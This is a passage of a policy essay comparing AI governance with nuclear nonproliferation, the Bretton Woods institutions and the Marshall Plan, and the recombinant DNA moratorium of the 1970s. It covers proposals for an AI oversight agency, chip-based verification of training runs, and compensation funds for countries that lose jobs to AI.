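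North Korea was a failure of enforcement. Inspectors did their job in 1992, when they found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration. Other governments spent a decade threatening and bargaining, but in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which allows withdrawal at three months' notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

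### How much the treaty explains

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he saw a possibility that 15, 20 or 25 would have them in the 1970s. In 2026, nine countries have them: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

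The gap between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to avert, so he had no reason to choose a low number. Many of the countries he probably had in mind also had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s partly because the bomb would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces. Taiwan stopped because the United States, on which it depended, forced it to.

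Countries that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each country was to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction depends on the accuracy of those estimates, but the finding is plausible. The treaty probably also made other pressures more effective. When the United States put pressure on South Korea in 1975, for example, it could specifically ask the country to ratify the treaty and let inspectors in.

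Alliances probably stopped more countries from building bombs than the treaty did, but the treaty probably stopped several that alliances would have missed. That would still be a large benefit from an agency with a few hundred inspectors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in poor condition in 2026, although almost all its members remain. Its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both failed to agree on a final document. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, which makes the two countries' promise to work towards disarmament look rather empty. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough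 for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It is too early to tell whether other governments will conclude that membership gives little protection or that building a bomb in secret is dangerous.

### Proposals for an AI agency

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Such a body would inspect the largest AI projects, test their safety and track the computing power they used. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

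Hassabis has also compared AI to nuclear weapons, and in February 2025 he told Axios that rules would have to be international (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). But he modelled the standards body he proposed in July 2026 on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund and must obey. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

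Under Hassabis's plan, the body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception of users. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, regardless of where it was made or whether its weights were public. Models below the frontier would be exempt. Hassabis wants most of the board to be independent and hopes to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

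The idea quickly attracted interest. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC would be an unusual supervisor of tests for biological weapons risks, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee organisations of this kind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a model from the first day.

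By the standards of 1946, Hassabis is proposing inspection alone. Competing laboratories would still do the dangerous work, and the inspectors would see a model near the end of its development. He does seem to share the consultants' worry about inspectors who know less than the people they inspect, because he wants the body to have enough money to hire leading researchers and enough computing power to develop its own secret tests. But a laboratory could use a powerful model internally for months before asking to release it. Similarly, FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering the enormous fraud he ran through an advisory business that they did not regulate.

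The industry also gains some influence over the regulator by paying for it. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that exempting smaller developers answers the charge that big companies want to hold back competitors, but the exemption answers it only in part. Thousands of brokerage firms fund FINRA, so no single firm can threaten its budget. The AI body would be funded by perhaps half a dozen laboratories, which would also help write its first tests.

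ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why foreign companies would submit to American approval. Access to the American market is a strong reason for a company that sells its models, but a weak one for a foreign company that publishes its weights for anyone to download free. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous capabilities could be in open models, beyond any government's control, within 18 months. If he is right, a national body would be useful mainly for restraining American laboratories and preparing tested methods for when other countries want to join.

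### Chips in place of uranium

An international agreement on AI would need something to count, and the best candidate is the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI. Like uranium, they are scarce and come from few places. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide from satellites.

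Inspectors could start with a register of chips, like the accounts kept for nuclear material. They could also check a chip's location by having a computer send it a message that only that chip can answer, and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the computer. Without such checks, chips go missing, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China the year before.

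Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or recommend products to shoppers. To make training checkable, a developer could save copies of a model at regular points, along with a record of the data it used. An inspector would then pick some of the intervals between copies at random and repeat the training to see whether it produces the next copy. If the developer has faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. Inspectors would have to do this inside the developer's own secure building to avoid taking away its trade secrets.

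Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six approaches to verification that could back each other up. Some use security features inside chips, others attach separate monitoring devices to them, and the rest depend on people, for example by protecting employees who report violations. They conclude that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the equipment. Their emphasis on several independent methods seems right after Iraq, where inspectors correctly accounted for the declared nuclear material but missed a secret weapons programme.

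The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of full speed would take about five years to reach the training limit. Small users would therefore pose little danger, at least with today's methods.

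But methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling by roughly two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 120 in four years. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computing power AI needs. The proposal therefore also restricts research into better methods. Such research would be far harder to police than chips, and policing it brings back the consultants' problem of having to watch scientists and students.

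### Where the comparison breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between AI and atomic energy. The most obvious is that anyone with a model's weights can copy them, whereas nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium. Control over chips only partly makes up for this. Running millions of copies takes a great many chips, but a criminal may need only one copy. An agency would therefore have to act before a developer publishes a dangerous model or a thief steals it, which makes laboratory security part of arms control.

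AI is also worth far more to civilians. In 1946 atomic energy had almost no commercial users, though people expected cheap electricity from it, so the Authority would have had few businesses to disrupt. An AI agency would have to inspect an industry that much of the economy uses. One possible incentive comes from the treaty of 1968, which offered countries help with nuclear power in return for inspection. Governments that control advanced chips could offer reliable access to them on similar terms. This would attract most countries but not China, which is trying to make its own chips.

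Private companies lead the development of AI, while governments controlled early nuclear research, but this difference is probably less important than it looks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical factories in dozens of countries. Owners have accepted these inspections because their governments require them and because inspectors follow rules that protect trade secrets.

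The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI is in the value of being ahead. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after an attack, more add little, so it can agree to stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to a government. A limit on the two leading countries would therefore be harder to agree on than the missile limits of 1972, and it would remain hard even if every chip in the world could report its location.

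An agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 might be easier. The United States and China could both want to keep AI that helps to make biological weapons away from terrorists and smaller states, just as the United States and the Soviet Union wanted few other countries to have the bomb. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would be a natural place to discuss it. But such an agreement would do little to limit the race between the two countries, just as the 1968 treaty did little to limit the one between the Americans and the Soviets. The American arsenal had already peaked by then, but the Soviet one kept growing for nearly two decades.

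## Bretton Woods, the trade agreement of 1947 and the Marshall Plan

While the talks on atomic energy were failing, many of the same governments were founding economic institutions, several of which still exist. In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, a resort in New Hampshire, and designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Twenty-three countries agreed on common trade rules in 1947, and from 1948 the United States paid for many of Western Europe's imports under the Marshall Plan. The founders of these institutions wanted countries to stay open to economic change without ruining the people it hurt, and many people now want the same for AI, though none of the institutions was designed to govern a technology.

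### The failures of the 1930s

The founders wanted above all to prevent a repeat of the 1930s. After the crash of 1929, governments tried to protect their own workers by keeping out foreign goods. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930 and other countries retaliated. From 1931 many governments also let their currencies fall, which made their exports cheaper at their neighbours' expense. The value of world trade fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1933, partly because prices collapsed.

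Each of these steps could make sense for the country that took it. Suppose a tariff saves 100,000 jobs at home and destroys 120,000 abroad. A government that answers only to its own voters may well impose it. But if two countries impose such tariffs on each other, each ends up 20,000 jobs worse off.

Before 1930 governments had largely left international cooperation to bankers. In *The Bretton Woods Moment*, Kahler describes how central banks worked together informally to maintain the gold standard, under which each currency was worth a fixed amount of gold. They exchanged information, arranged loans and in 1930 founded the Bank for International Settlements, which became a club for central bankers. But they tended to think that following the rules of the gold standard was enough cooperation, and those rules made slumps worse. Private cartels fixed prices and output in many industries, and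 by one estimate governed 40% of world trade by the start of the Second World War. Governments tried to agree on a remedy at a conference in London in June 1933, but failed.

### How the new institutions worked

Each member of the IMF fixed the value of its currency in gold or dollars, and the United States sold gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. The IMF could not object if a government changed its initial rate by up to 10%. For a larger change, the IMF had to agree that the country was in "fundamental disequilibrium", a term the founders never defined. Exchange rates were therefore steady from month to month, but a government could still devalue if the alternative was mass unemployment.

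Members could also borrow from the IMF. Each paid in a quota, and the quotas set at Bretton Woods totaled $8.8 billion. A member that ran short of foreign currency could normally draw a quarter of its quota in a year, so Britain, with a quota of $1.3 billion, could draw $325 million. Such a loan could help a country get through a bad harvest without banning imports.

According to a history of Bretton Woods by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the British economist John Maynard Keynes and the American official Harry Dexter White also agreed that governments should be free to control the movement of capital. Without such controls, investors might move their money abroad within days of a government cutting interest rates to create jobs.

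The World Bank made longer loans, at first to rebuild Europe and later mostly to poorer countries. Its members paid in a fifth of its capital and guaranteed the rest, which let it borrow cheaply from private investors. Its first loan was $250 million to France in 1947.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, members bargained over tariffs in pairs, but a cut one country offered another had to apply to all members. If Britain persuaded the United States to halve its tariff on woollen cloth, for example, the lower tariff would apply to Italian cloth too. A government could withdraw a cut if a surge of imports seriously injured its own producers.

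Marshall aid came to about $13 billion over four years, mostly in grants. A French factory that needed an American machine paid for it in francs, and the American government paid the supplier in dollars. The francs went into an account that the French government could draw on only with American consent. This gave American officials some influence over economic policy, and they pressed governments to balance their budgets, stabilise prices and lower the trade barriers between them. Recipients also had to plan the recovery together through an organisation that later became the OECD.

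### Embedded liberalism and the miners' fund

In 1982 the political scientist John Ruggie called the idea behind these arrangements "embedded liberalism". Governments had put open markets ahead of jobs at home under the gold standard, then put jobs first in the 1930s and given up on cooperation. Ruggie argued that post-war governments agreed to open up trade while keeping the power to shield their people from the shocks it caused. The dockers' agreement of 1960 was a similar bargain on a small scale, in which the men accepted new methods in return for security.

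The European Coal and Steel Community was an unusually direct application of this idea. Six countries, including France and West Germany, opened a common market for coal and steel in 1953. They knew that competition would close some mines, particularly in Belgium. The Community therefore taxed coal and steel producers, at less than 1% of the value of their output, and used some of the money to help workers who lost their jobs. It normally paid half the cost of this help, and the worker's government paid the other half. A displaced miner could receive an allowance while he looked for work, a supplement if his new job paid less, and help with the cost of retraining or moving. The treaty covered workers displaced by new machinery as well as those displaced by trade.

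The miners soon needed this help because, from the late 1950s, cheap oil replaced coal much faster than the founders had expected. West Germany had about 607,000 coal miners in 1957 and about 250,000 in 1970. The six governments amended the treaty in 1960 so that the fund could cover such changes in the market.

Paying miners to move was less successful. In the 1950s planners hoped that 5,000 men would leave the declining pits of central and southern France for Lorraine, where there were jobs, but only a few hundred went.

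Other countries often neglected the protective half of the bargain. The United States did not create a programme for workers displaced by trade until 1962, and officials approved no workers' claims under it for seven years. In the *2025 Per Jacobsson Foundation Lecture*, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore, told an IMF audience that domestic policy had failed the workers and communities who were losing out, and that the United States had even reduced its support while trade was opening up. This is a good reason to write compensation into an international agreement, as the six coal and steel countries did, because a later government can cut a domestic programme much more easily than it can leave a treaty.

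### Where the plans failed

Much of what the founders planned did not happen. The Carnegie Endowment points out that, according to the first major study of Bretton Woods, the system was dead by 1949, while a leading scholar today thinks it did not begin until the late 1950s.

The system's first serious test went badly. In 1946 the United States lent Britain $3.75 billion on the condition that foreigners who earned pounds could soon exchange them for dollars. Britain allowed this on 15 July 1947. Most countries wanted dollars to buy American food and machinery, so Britain lost about $1 billion and had to suspend the exchange on 20 August. The loss was about three times what Britain could have drawn from the IMF in a year. Other European countries were also running out of dollars, but the IMF held back because it feared exhausting its resources. The United States filled the gap with the Marshall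 Plan, which had not been planned at Bretton Woods.

The founders also wanted an International Trade Organization, whose charter would have linked trade rules to full employment and development. Opposition in the American Congress and the British Parliament defeated it. GATT, a much more modest agreement on tariffs, took its place for nearly fifty years.

The main European currencies became convertible for trade only at the end of 1958. By 1971, foreign governments held several times as many dollars as the American gold stock could cover, and in August President Nixon stopped exchanging them for gold. The exchange-rate system had worked roughly as designed for less than 13 years.

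The postwar settlement also left out much of the world. The Soviet Union took part in the Bretton Woods negotiations but never ratified the agreement, and it kept Eastern Europe out of the Marshall Plan. Most of Africa and much of Asia were still colonies and had no delegates. When they became independent, they joined institutions whose rules others had written, and in the 1970s they campaigned for a New International Economic Order that would give them a larger share of the gains. In later decades, the IMF and the World Bank often required poorer countries to open up to foreign capital before they could borrow. As the Carnegie Endowment notes, this reversed the founders' aim of protecting governments from such pressure.

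### How much of the growth they explain

Output per person in Western Europe grew by about 4% a year between 1950 and 1973, up from less than 1% a year between 1913 and 1950. The exchange-rate system probably explains little of this, because growth was already fast before currencies became convertible. Europe could also grow quickly by adopting methods that American firms already used.

The Marshall Plan is harder to judge. The economic historians Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1991 that the money did fairly little by itself. Marshall aid averaged roughly 2.5% of the recipients' national income. If all of it had gone into new investment earning a generous 20% a year, output would have grown half a percentage point faster each year and been about 2% higher after four years. Western Europe's output rose by about a third between 1947 and 1951. They gave more credit to the conditions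 attached to the aid, and argued that the money let governments lift price controls and balance budgets without cutting living standards so far that voters rebelled.

The British historian Alan Milward was more sceptical, arguing in 1984 that Europe was already recovering strongly in 1947 and was short of dollars because it was importing so much machinery. He thought that without the aid, people would have consumed less for a few years, but most countries would still have recovered. The economist Tyler Cowen has pointed out that Britain received more than twice as much aid as West Germany and grew more slowly. That comparison is weak, because West Germany had further to recover and reformed its currency in 1948.

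DeLong and Eichengreen's account seems the most plausible, though it is hard to know which governments would have freed their markets anyway. Spain, which received no Marshall aid, offers a rough check. Its economy grew fastest after 1959, when it loosened its controls with help from the IMF. This suggests that policy mattered more than Marshall aid.

The evidence that GATT increased trade is mixed. The economist Andrew Rose found in 2004 that members did not clearly trade more than non-members. Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei then found a large effect for industrial countries, which had cut their tariffs substantially, but little effect for developing countries, most of which had not. The agreement probably increased trade where governments used it to cut tariffs.

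As well as growth, the founders wanted to stop a slump from turning into a trade war, and for a long time the institutions seem to have helped. World trade fell by about 12% in 2009, but governments raised few tariffs. GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, are only part of the reason, because by then governments could also respond with floating exchange rates and public spending. In 2025 the United States raised its tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s.

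### Whether the conditions of 1944 hold for AI

Nearly everyone at Bretton Woods had lived through the Depression, and most of their countries were still at war. Yelizarova concludes in *The Missing Institution* that crisis rather than consensus produced the agreement. She is a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, which studies how to share wealth from AI.

AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to the Second World War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites scholars who contrast today's disagreement about AI with the unified response to Hiroshima. That response was less unified than they suggest, since the postwar talks on international control of atomic weapons failed.

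A smaller shock might be enough. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior OECD official, argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments can move quickly when they want to. They founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, about a year after the Arab oil embargo began. But the embargo hurt all the main oil importers at once. If AI takes jobs gradually, in one occupation or country after another, finance ministers may never all have to act at the same time. Waiting for a disaster would also defeat much of the purpose of an institution meant to prevent one.

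The United States was dominant after the war. It made about half of the world's manufactured goods and held most of the gold that governments owned. It spent a little over 1% of its national income each year on Marshall aid, partly because it feared that poverty would bring communists to power.

The United States still leads in AI. Another article by Ramos, *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* in Prothom Alo, cites figures from Stanford's AI Index that put private investment in AI in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. These figures exclude China's large state spending, and the same index lists 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones. The United States could afford an international settlement but seems unwilling to pay for one. Ramos points out that it has abolished its foreign aid agency and distanced itself from UNESCO and the World Health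 Organization.

China has announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries, which promises to help developing countries use AI. All the founding members are partners in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Such competition could make money available, as the Cold War did for the Marshall Plan, though each side would probably attach conditions that favoured its own technology. Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026) describes separate agreements among mid-sized countries to share digital infrastructure.

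Advance planning is probably the easiest condition to meet. Keynes and White began drafting their plans in 1941 and 1942, backed by the British and American treasuries. The equivalent work on AI is much smaller. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed *We Must Act Now*, but Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, notes that the statement is only four sentences long. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that later that month 46 people from laboratories, unions and other organisations spent two days in Washington working through two scenarios for the economy. Yelizarova wants a draft ready when a crisis comes. That seems sensible, provided the draft is easy to change, since even Keynes and White badly underestimated how many dollars Europe would need.

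Kahler gives another reason not to expect a second Bretton Woods. He thinks formal organisations of governments dominated the world economy only briefly, when markets were mostly closed and states were unusually strong. Before and since, private networks and informal clubs have governed much of it. AI governance already looks like this. The failure of the central bankers' club is a reason not to rely on AI laboratories to coordinate among themselves, because the bankers, too, were experts who met often and largely agreed.

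### Proposals that borrow the model

Some proposals take little from Bretton Woods except its name. A paper from the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) suggests a "Bretton Woods for algorithms" to keep countries from splitting into rival AI systems. An article for the World Economic Forum (2025) proposes that willing countries and companies adopt a "model passport" that makes AI more transparent, and that a task force draft the charter of a new organisation. Common rules like these might be useful, but governments listened to the IMF largely because it had money to lend.

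Rules can work without money if breaking them has serious consequences. In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman recommends copying the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. Experts from member countries review each other's countries, and foreign banks may avoid a country that does badly. This approach could work for AI safety standards if countries that ignored them lost access to advanced chips or important markets, but it would not compensate anyone for lost work.

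The case for compensation between countries is strong. Many poor countries have developed by selling cheap labour, first in factories and more recently in offices. The Philippines employs nearly two million people in call centres and similar services for foreign companies. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could reverse this route to development, according to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). If an American company replaces a Manila call centre with software, the Philippines loses wages and taxes while most of the profit goes to the United States. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that countries other than the one where an AI company has its headquarters also have a claim on its profits, because people in many countries supplied the data, labour and materials. The moral claim is reasonable, but it gives the Philippines no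 power to tax the company.

Yelizarova proposes a global dividend, a regular payment to every person from a fund that holds some of the wealth AI creates. Alaska pays a similar dividend from its oil revenue, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year to each resident. Paying $1,000 to everyone in the world would cost about $8 trillion, or roughly 7% of world output. She would therefore start with the poorest communities. Paying $100 a year to the poorest billion people would cost $100 billion, less than a thousandth of world output.

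It is less clear who would pay. Researchers have suggested a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Yelizarova thinks this is too weak, because companies can shift their profits or reinvest them. A fund could instead own shares in the companies, which would give it a legal claim, but somebody would have to buy the shares before anyone knew which companies would win. Governments could also tax AI profits and pass on some of the money. The United States would have to agree to most versions of this, and it has withdrawn from a much more modest arrangement, the 2021 deal on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Dozens of countries still apply that tax, so IPS Journal goes a little too far in saying the effort has unravelled. But in January 2026 those countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the tax's main provisions.

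A poorer country could act alone by taxing the use of AI within its borders. *Position* (2026) recommends usage-based "token taxes" because a few rich countries have most of the chips and AI companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes. If firms in Kenya spent $1 million on an American model and the tax were 10%, Kenya would collect $100,000 without having a laboratory or a data centre. But Kenyan firms would probably bear much of the cost, and some would switch to free models on their own computers. The United States might also retaliate. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

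A useful precedent for a fund for countries that lose revenue is Stabex, which the European Community set up in 1975 to compensate countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific when their earnings from exports such as coffee and groundnuts fell. When prices collapsed around 1980, it could pay only about half of the valid claims. A fund for losses caused by AI could face the same problem, since many countries might lose office work in the same few years. The losses would also last longer. A loan can help a country through a bad year for coffee, but a country whose call centres have closed for good needs grants or investment in another industry.

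The funds officials have proposed would mainly help countries use AI. In February 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for $3 billion to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). The Marshall Plan cost about 5% of one year's American output, which today would be around $1.5 trillion, or 500 times what Guterres requested. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund* that Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, has suggested a $10 billion fund for Africa to anchor a wider $50 billion effort. The $10 billion is about $7 for each African. Governments in poorer countries can't easily add much, because many are heavily in debt. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into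 the AI Race*, thinks they would do better to make it easier for businesses to adopt AI than to pay for expensive industrial policies.

McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that spending on AI in poorer countries could make them more dependent on large technology companies. Marshall aid had a similar effect at first, since Europeans spent most of it on American goods. But a French factory kept its American machine after the aid ended, whereas a hospital that rents an AI model loses access to it when the subscription ends. Donors could reduce this risk by paying for open models and local computing, though the chips would still come from abroad.

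### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel's 40 members review evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, but have no power to regulate. The United States was one of two countries that voted against their appointment.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities, and that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and a yearly report can only partly solve it. The panel has also started publishing short briefs on fast-moving subjects, which should help.

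Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in United Nations negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he argues that the UN's AI panel needs both scientific independence and political support, because such bodies lose authority if they neglect either. The UN's climate panel balanced the two fairly well, but governments did not agree on binding emissions limits until 1997, nine years after they founded it.

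The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, and have to seek agreement on priority areas before a wider review of digital cooperation that September. Even if they succeed, governments would still have to negotiate and fund any institution. In the meantime, the panel could usefully measure which countries are losing export earnings to AI, because a compensation fund would need those figures before it could pay claims.

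## Moratoria in genetic research

The United Nations panel on AI can only advise governments, which may take years to respond. Scientists can sometimes act sooner by agreeing among themselves not to do something. Such restraint means leaving a technology undeveloped or unused even though it is feasible and someone would gain from it. Biologists tried this with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and have tried it with human embryo editing since 2015 and "mirror life" since 2024.

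### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up the right piece can produce a human protein such as insulin. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, traces concern about the research to 1971, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells cancerous in a dish. Microbiologists urged Berg to drop the experiment, and he did early in 1972.

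Many of the people entering the field were chemists by training and had never learned how to avoid infecting themselves. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces much of the fear and excitement to two of Berg's graduate students. Janet Mertz's planned experiment led to a first meeting in 1973 on the hazards. John Morrow then helped show that bacteria could copy animal genes, which made the method look far more useful.

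In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause left out a much larger group of experiments, those using ordinary animal DNA, because the organisers could not agree about them. They asked only that scientists weigh such work carefully.

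The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that it was "universally observed". That is hard to prove, because nobody was inspecting laboratories, but no violation is known. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to invent the method. At least one company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a note telling customers not to use them for these experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the same work.

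### How risk tiers replaced the pause

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Peterson reports that some were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous, in case doing so made the pause permanent. Others thought governments would ban the whole field if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting safety rules to match. The participants then no longer had to choose between allowing all experiments or none.

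Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels.

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
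| Moderate | Most work with animal viruses or mammalian DNA | Gloves, lowered air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could produce a severe disease | Airlocks, showers, filtered air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

A few experiments remained off limits, including any with DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Scientists who used them might be allowed to work in a less elaborate room, which would save money. Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars modifying his. The containment tiers gave researchers a selfish reason to develop safer methods, which a plain ban would not have done.

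A law professor also told the participants that they could be held liable if their work hurt anyone. This seems to have made the case for rules more persuasive.

### The guidelines and their relaxation

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. Its advisory committee's first draft was weaker than the Asilomar statement, and the committee tightened it after 48 biologists at one workshop signed a protest. NIH (1976) announced on 23 June that the final guidelines applied to its own laboratories and to anyone working under its grants and contracts, but the agency had no power over private companies.

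Johnson (1982) records in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies adopted the same rules for work they funded, and that most companies followed them voluntarily. Companies did face some pressure to comply. Peterson notes that the health secretary had the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Congress considered several bills in 1977, including a total moratorium, but passed none of them.

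The rules then loosened quickly. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and the work produced no known escapes. By 1978 officials considered the original rules unnecessarily strict. About 80% of all studies used a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with that strain in January 1980 and exempted it in July 1981. David Baltimore, one of the scientists who had called for the pause, proposed making the whole code voluntary. The NIH rejected his proposal in 1982 and kept a shorter set of rules for institutions it funded.

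In his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that all this set research back by two or three years at most. Walters, who served on the advisory committee, thinks the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 rules was a bigger problem than their strictness. A strict rule does little harm if officials can revise it within months in response to evidence, but the first major revision took two and a half years.

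In hindsight, the pause probably prevented very little harm. It was still a reasonable precaution, because nobody in 1974 had the data to know that, and finding out delayed only part of one field by several years.

### Heritable genome editing

If the DNA of an early embryo is changed, the person it becomes can pass the change to their children. Editing DNA became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, an international summit in Washington chaired by David Baltimore concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed to it. The summit concluded that laboratory research could continue in the meantime.

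This line is easier to draw than the one at Asilomar. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the ban on such editing, points out that research on modified microbes is hard to separate from their use because a microbe can escape. An embryo in a dish can lead to a pregnancy only if someone deliberately transfers it to a uterus.

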